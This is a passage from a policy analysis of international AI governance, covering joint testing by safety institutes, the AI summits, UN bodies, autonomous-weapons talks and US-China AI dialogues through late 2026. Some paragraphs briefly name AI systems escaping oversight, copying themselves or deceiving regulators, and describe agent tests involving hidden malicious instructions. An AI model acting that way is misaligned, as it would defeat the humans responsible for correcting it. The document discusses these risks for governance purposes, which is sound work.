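The safest area for cooperation may not be the most useful. Verifying computing power would support a limit on training, which the United States or China might reject however good the verification is. Both may be more willing to prevent biological misuse, but that requires a kind of evaluation that is risky to share. Protocols are a partial exception, because a common definition of an "AI incident" would expose almost nothing, and an incident notification system could not work well without one.

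### Joint testing by government institutes

Friendly governments have already tried to keep evaluation on a separate track. In 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

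The network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, and a larger exercise in early 2025 covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of this third exercise. One strand covered cybersecurity, and in the other, testers gave two models tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to find a fake passport or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file it had to read. Two more models judged the results, and human reviewers checked their judgements.

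The participants cared more about improving their methods than about the scores. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so if a treaty relied on such judges, the language of a test would be another source of false alarms. The published exercises centred on harms in different languages, fraud, leaks and cybersecurity, and left out biological weapons. Even friendly governments may prefer to share the less sensitive tests, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should withhold some information from the network.

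A government can take part in a joint test without being able to check the results itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to classify what each member did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the reports do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. If joint tests were used to enforce an AI treaty, members that did not run models would have to trust other members' results, a role China would be unlikely to accept.

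The network shows that technical cooperation can go ahead without a political package, but it still depends on domestic politics. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing its measures. *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that by November the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. The US government is unlikely to show China how it tests models if it won't show its own public.

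### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on whether the United States and China want the same things. It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American policy documents, collected in April 2024 from governments and companies. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line, picked out 430 passages, and sorted them by the risk or policy discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

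| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and others | Evaluation, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, liability, risk assessment, controls on computing power and data |

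The United States and China agree most strongly on fairly ordinary matters. Evaluation gets a moderate rating because both countries want it but test for different things. In American documents, the question was whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. The closest Chinese equivalent, a benchmark by a state-linked institute, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI's possible use in making chemical or biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

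Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a form of unbundling in response. The two governments would discuss tests for dangers to national security and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state groups. Separate talks on technical standards would cover the reliability of commercial products and exclude national security. The standards talks would probably be easier, but they would do less about the most serious risks.

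The study is already dated. American executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an expert who sees China taking AI risks more seriously than before, so the two countries may have moved in opposite directions. Even with newer documents, the study would be limited by its deliberate use of domestic texts, which show what a government or company wants at home. China can require its own developers to test their models and still refuse to let Americans see the results, and the weak overlap on disclosure suggests that access to them would be difficult to negotiate.

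### Several risks from one model

A general-purpose model can write software, explain virology and operate other programs, so its developer releases all of these abilities in a single decision. Suppose separate agreements on biological attacks, cyberattacks and fraud each allow a release if the chance of a disaster of that kind is no more than 2 per cent. A model at the limit on all three would have about a 5.9 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, if the risks are independent. The officials applying each agreement would approve it, although all of them might object if they saw the total.

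Some dangers also cross the boundaries between tracks. An AI agent might break into a DNA company's computers and turn off the screening. Cybersecurity officials might record a minor intrusion, while biosecurity officials would see a company that had followed every rule. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, identifies AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security as a risk. Such an attack could make nuclear war more likely even if every government kept its promise about launch decisions.

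Loss of control is the risk least suited to narrow tracks. It occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. DNA screening and the nuclear pledge would each block one way for such a system to do harm, but nobody can list all the others in advance. Governments would need measures that apply whatever the system is trying to do, such as tests of its ability to copy itself, software that monitors it, or limits on training.

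Governments could negotiate these measures separately. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly assess monitoring and control systems without most of the risks of evaluating the models directly. It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments both want such talks. In the 2024 documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese texts about AI that copies itself or escapes oversight, but much more in American ones. Scientists from both countries went further in a statement from their unofficial talks in Beijing, which named self-replication and the deception of regulators as red lines.

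Governments could keep their agreements separate but reduce the gaps by using one set of tests of AI models before release and sending the results to the officials responsible for each danger. They could then assess the combined risk without settling every issue in one bargain. But if the evaluation talks broke down, every agreement that relied on the tests would suffer, even if the agreements were not formally linked.

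## The agendas of the AI summits and the United Nations

Britain convened the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and the agenda grew. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 covered economic growth, science, training and wider access to AI as well as safety. The summits therefore offer some evidence on whether a broader agenda attracts more countries, and on what happens to the safety commitments when it does.

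### From Bletchley to New Delhi

James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China were among the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigned developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing those systems. It only encouraged the developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities, so a government could hardly violate the declaration.

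At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The accompanying declaration, published by the UK government, supported the creation of AI safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China did not join either group. The ministers promised to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to make their safety tests compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The threshold promise is the most specific safety promise of the four summits because anyone can check whether governments have published the thresholds. Several of these governments later ran joint model tests, but the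 next summit's statement contained no thresholds.

That summit met in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities that include avoiding market concentration, improving the future of work and making AI sustainable for the planet. HCAMag counted 64 signatories, including China. ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, and reported that the United States and Britain had refused to sign.

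All three countries signed the declaration in New Delhi. *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes its seven pillars, one of which concerns secure and trusted systems. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 endorsers. The totals of 88 and 91 both include international organisations as well as countries. The declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

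| Summit | Main subjects | Endorsers | US | China | Britain | Most specific new safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encouraging developers to be open about dangerous abilities |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Agreeing risk thresholds and compatible tests |
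| Paris, 2025 | Access, openness, jobs, competition, sustainability | About 60 | No | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access, growth, science, skills, trusted systems | 88 to 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None beyond voluntary principles |

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Why the signatures changed

The two governments that refused to sign the Paris statement seem to have had nearly opposite complaints. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Britain's explanation supports the view that widening the agenda had diluted its safety content. But Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the United States, and complaining about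 vagueness would have been a convenient way to do so.

The summits only partly support the view that each added subject brought in more countries and left less room for safety. The totals roughly fit, since the number of endorsers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the safety commitments became weaker. The individual summits fit less well. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda but lost China's endorsement. Paris added many more subjects but lost the endorsements of the United States and Britain, two of the countries whose developers and testers matter most to safety. The totals also depend on whom the host invited. Britain chose a small group for Bletchley, so the short list of signatories does not show that other countries found a declaration on safety unattractive.

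Changes of government offer a second, partial explanation. President Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and President Trump's refused to sign in Paris three weeks after he took office. Britain's Labour government, elected between the Seoul and Paris summits, also refused in Paris. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although its agenda was at least as broad. The change of president can help explain why the United States rejected a text in Paris that Biden's administration might have accepted, but it cannot explain why the same two governments endorsed the later declaration.

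The hosts' interests probably explain much of the change in content. Britain wanted to talk about extreme risks, France about investment and European companies, and India about development. Each could write most of its own agenda, so none needed to bargain with the others over it. With only four summits, each under a different host, nobody can separate the effects of a broader agenda from those of the host's priorities and American politics.

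The summits also reveal little about linkage in the strict sense. No country at New Delhi accepted a safety duty in return for computing power, and none could withdraw its support for one pillar because another country had neglected a different one. The declaration covered the subjects together without making any of them conditional on the rest. A binding training cap would have wrecked the hypothetical bargain over chips and test results, but a paragraph on training caps in a voluntary declaration would constrain the United States far less. A long declaration can therefore attract nearly everyone. The 88 endorsements are weak evidence that the same countries would accept a package of binding obligations.

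### The UN's civilian track

All four summits dealt with civilian AI. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says that it covers only civil applications, as the earlier summits did. The United Nations has drawn the same boundary more formally.

In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They spent much of the next year negotiating the details. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact's commitments. By mid-July, a further United Nations draft explicitly limited the work of the panel and the Dialogue to that domain. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's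 *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Leaving out military AI probably made it easier for governments with large weapons programmes to accept the panel. But the boundary is awkward, because the same model can serve civilian and military users. The panel's subject includes a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen but apparently not an army's use of a similar model to plan cyberattacks, although the dangerous ability and many of the tests for it would be the same.

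The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Its annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year to discuss subjects that include safe systems, human rights, open-source models and help for countries with little AI capacity. The Dialogue's format rules out most bargaining. Camelli and de Mooij, researchers at New York University, call it a "non-negotiating format" in a paper discussed below.

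The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States took part only at the working level, with a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

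Tanner and colleagues also report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations held beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, ranked safety first. Most countries have no frontier developers, so their governments have more to gain from access to computing power and training than from rules on models built elsewhere.

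This difference in priorities might make an exchange possible. Poorer countries could accept rules on DNA screening, for instance, in return for computing power. But the states that could supply most of that computing power are the United States and China. The panel's first report estimated that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. Neither needs the permission of poorer countries to develop frontier AI, so those countries have little leverage over how it is developed.

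The panel also reported that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report could help governments reach the shared understanding that Haas considered necessary for substantive linkage. At present it gives them a common description of the risks but does not address which risks belong in the same agreement.

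Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes of the meeting. It was not one of the four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs identified afterwards. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were:

- AI's promise for development, if countries build their own capacity
- The need to narrow gaps in computing power, data and skills
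- Protection of human rights, and of children in particular
- International cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

This list is closer to what governments had asked for than to what the other groups wanted. It also confirms that putting safety on a broad agenda does not guarantee it a place in the conclusions. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups had asked for much more specific language in the co-chairs' summary, including prohibitions on lethal uses of AI and on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The request on lethal uses conflicted with the exclusion of military AI, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

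The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may achieve something more definite. Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs, who will come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are to negotiate "common understandings on priority areas" with governments. These understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

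Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN to use the two meetings to prepare a single "roadmap" with six annexes. One would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would give countries better access to computing power, perhaps through a voluntary fund. They argue that climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into one framework. The Montreal Protocol, with its narrow subject, is a counterexample. If a government could accept the annex on access and ignore the one on evaluation, the roadmap would in effect be a collection of separate agreements.

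Governments that want access to AI can also seek it outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. If these groups provide computing power or investment without requiring safety commitments, their members will have less reason to make such commitments at the UN in return for the same help. Competition between China and the United States would therefore raise the reservation values of the countries they are trying to recruit.

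### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, would begin negotiations on binding rules. Guterres had set the end of that year as the deadline.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations, and by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single objection could stop them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

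| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

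Løvold edits a newsletter for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on corridor conversations with delegates. They told him that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions permitting negotiations of any kind. An Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), confirms that governments agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called this a significant achievement.

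The talks had most of the advantages that people claim for a separate track. The subject was fairly narrow, specialists had studied it for years, and a large majority wanted an agreement. The talks did not lead to a negotiation because Russia and the United States are developing these weapons, want more freedom to do so, and could each block one. The majority repeatedly weakened its proposal, but it had nothing to offer on another subject that might have made restrictions worthwhile for either country. Pakistan's veto over a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs created a similar impasse.

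A package would not necessarily have done better, because it is hard to think of a concession from Brazil or Austria that would persuade Russia to limit weapons it expects to use in a war. The 98 supporters might now negotiate outside the Convention, as other governments did over landmines, but probably without the countries whose autonomous weapons worry them most.

### Nuclear command and other military uses

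The UN General Assembly has addressed the wider field of military AI in another set of resolutions. Its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* promotes dialogue about the risks to international peace and security, and supports a role for companies and researchers in that dialogue. The resolution does not prohibit any use of AI.

In late 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Well over a hundred countries voted for it and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. A year earlier, the United States and China had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American vote suggests that a government may accept this principle in a short statement with one rival and still resist letting the rest of the world set terms for its nuclear forces. The change of American president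 between the two decisions may also have mattered.

Governments have also held a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, outside the UN. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a brief call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them.

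At the military summits, the subject stayed much the same and the texts became more detailed, while the number of endorsers fell. At the civilian summits, the agenda grew, the safety commitments became weaker, and the number of endorsers rose. This suggests that the commitments in a text affect governments' support more than the number of subjects it covers. However, American policy changed during both series of summits, and neither kind of text was legally binding.

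In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which covered many military uses of AI and included human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later, China agreed to the nuclear principle with the United States. The principle may have become acceptable to China once it was separated from the larger text. China may equally have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, from which it could expect one in return.

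### The Manchester Compact

Britain has now proposed putting several civilian AI issues back together. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- Human oversight: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
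- Disclosure: developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- Beneficial use: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three guardrails are technically connected. Outside experts cannot check a developer that discloses nothing, and people are more likely to notice that a system is going wrong if someone tests it and reports incidents. This connection makes the Compact a more coherent package than the New Delhi declaration, and the three guardrails return to the concerns of Bletchley. The fourth guardrail is much vaguer. It may help the Compact appeal to governments that want benefits from AI, but it includes no promise of computing power or money. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of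 its AI Security Institute, but that expertise is useful mainly to governments that already have models to test or regulate.

The four guardrails are also still too general to show what a government would have to do. Under the disclosure guardrail, developers should be "quick to report incidents". Britain's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by comparison, would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may supply the missing numbers. Adding them would make the Compact more useful, but the military summits suggest that it could also reduce support for the Compact.

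Britain has not put the guardrails into its own law. It intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting may reassure British companies that they will not face stricter rules than their rivals. But Britain is also asking other governments to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home, and a failure to agree in the G20 could delay rules it could have adopted alone.

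The G20 is smaller than the UN, but its members include the United States, China and Russia. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" in its headline and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to it. If Britain went ahead and neither the United States nor China joined, the members would share at most the remaining tenth or so of the computing power the UN panel measured.

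## United States–China talks on AI since 2024

The United States and China, which hold about nine-tenths of the computing power the UN panel counted, have also negotiated directly. Only their first official talks, in Geneva, dealt with AI alone. Since then they have discussed it at meetings that also covered tariffs, minerals, Taiwan and nuclear weapons. Their record therefore offers some evidence on whether governments that discuss AI alongside other issues trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

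### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to form a working group on AI, but CNAS (2024) found the following April that their governments had made little progress in defining it. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China's science, industry and internet agencies attended in a supporting role. China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier talks on climate change.

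The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the meeting never seriously discussed frontier risks. A few months later, the United States hosted friendly governments' AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

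China complained about chip export controls in Geneva even though the meeting was about AI alone. There is no sign that it offered safety commitments in return for lifting the controls, so the meeting doesn't show whether such a trade would have worked.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted by Lonergan. They did not make this agreement conditional on chips or trade. They also kept it separate from wider nuclear diplomacy, since China had suspended arms control talks in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

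### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva talks during its first year, and its negotiations with China over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Geopolitechs attributes the administration's greater interest in talks in 2026 largely to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in software and quickly turn them into working attacks. On 24 April, an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit.

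Mythos gave the United States reasons to want Chinese safety measures that matched its own. If American companies had to submit powerful models for review before release, Chinese companies could use the delay to catch up. If the United States restricted access to such models but China did not, criminals and terrorists could get the same abilities from a Chinese model. Both problems call for an exchange within a single issue, in which each country restrains its developers because the other does.

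After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Relations had been improving for months. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and that China had suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

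Neither government described the AI talks as part of a trade, though events could be read as an exchange of chips for minerals and AI talks. The US government was also poorly organized to negotiate one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the AI talks, told CNBC that he knew nothing about new approvals of H200 chip sales and that the Commerce Department decided such matters, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent also ran the trade talks with China, so he could more easily link AI to tariffs than to chips.

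Bessent and some Chinese observers disagreed about why the United States wanted to talk. Bessent doubted that the two countries would be holding discussions if China were ahead in AI, and he spoke of spreading American practices and values to the rest of the world. Geopolitechs describes a Chinese view that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. If Chinese officials hold that view, they will take an American proposal on safety as evidence that China's position is improving, and will see less reason to make concessions for an agreement.

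### New York and Washington, September 2026

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the next meeting as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. But Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, ended up discussing AI during trade consultations in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. The United States proposed the incident notification system at the meeting.

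The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had wanted the two governments to raise a more demanding subject, the pace of frontier development. It argued that important groups might not take the idea of slowing down seriously until at least one government signalled that it was a possibility. The governments announced no limit on the pace of development.

At the summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The other outcomes listed by ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) included:

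- a two-month extension of the trade truce
- further work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods
- Chinese imports of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028
- a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces

The United States also wanted China to restore shipments of rare earths, but the two sides agreed only to keep working on the problem. They announced the AI channel anyway. If the channel had been part of a package that required agreement on every issue, the rare earths dispute would have delayed it.

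Their official texts on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost clause by clause, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. A few differences remain:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
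| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the name, but China's text kept the ordinary term. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if an American official later argued that an "SI incident" involves only the most powerful models.

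A larger problem is that neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, went further than the shared text by affirming that AI must stay under human control, but it did not explain what that would require of either government.

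### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover rapid warnings about serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before deployment, and human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Assessing models before deployment would be the most demanding of these. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese companies. They would probably refuse inspections of training data, model weights or code, but the Americans may see little value in a promise that nobody can check against those things.

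Two days later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thought the scandal had ended what little hope remained for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected tighter chip controls but thought the talks would survive. He noted that a body affiliated with China's internet regulator had just published a report on frontier AI that assessed its risks much as Western experts do.

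On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that the rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and that it took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

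On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said more narrowly that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This second version might not cover a drone choosing a single target, as the first would. Bessent added that the countries' competition over AI would not affect this understanding, making clear that the United States regarded the two matters as separate.

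China's official account did not confirm an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention the armed forces. The account also reported a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, thus distinguishing what Xi had urged from what both leaders had accepted.

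Trump gave a third version, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the leaders' positions as contrasting.

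The leaders may well have agreed in conversation on roughly what Bessent described, since China had accepted the nuclear version in 2024. China may have left that understanding out because the wording was unsettled or because it did not want to limit other uses of military AI. Bessent may also have described a general remark about human control as something more definite. Until the governments publish a common text, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima sentence or the September announcement.

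Xi and Trump also issued a declaration with President Putin of Russia that day. It said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) covers its commitments on the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Because it came from three nuclear powers, the declaration would have been a natural place for Xi and Trump to make a joint promise about humans and military AI, if they had had one ready.

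The new dialogue had produced no published result by the time the leaders met. MacCarthy wrote that technical discussions were scheduled before the summit, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned a session of the dialogue. Officials may have used the dialogue to prepare the military understanding, but the public record does not show that they did.

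### Shared meetings and separate promises

| Meeting | Other business | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None formally, though China raised American restrictions | No announced agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Relations in general | Human control over nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trade, investment and technology | Agreement to hold AI talks |
| New York, September 2026 | Trade | American proposal for incident notification |
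| Washington, September 2026 | Tariffs, coal, rare earths, military communications | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tariffs, farm goods, Iran, Taiwan | By the American account, humans involved in military decisions |

The two governments have discussed AI at meetings with crowded agendas, but neither has publicly made an AI promise conditional on another issue. The Geneva meeting had the narrowest agenda and achieved the least, while the meeting with the busiest agenda produced a dialogue and a channel. This difference doesn't show that bundling works better, because the leaders had the authority to conclude agreements and the officials in Geneva did not. Combining issues in one meeting is as much a convenience as a bargaining method, since presidents meet rarely and can settle a small question while they are together for other reasons.

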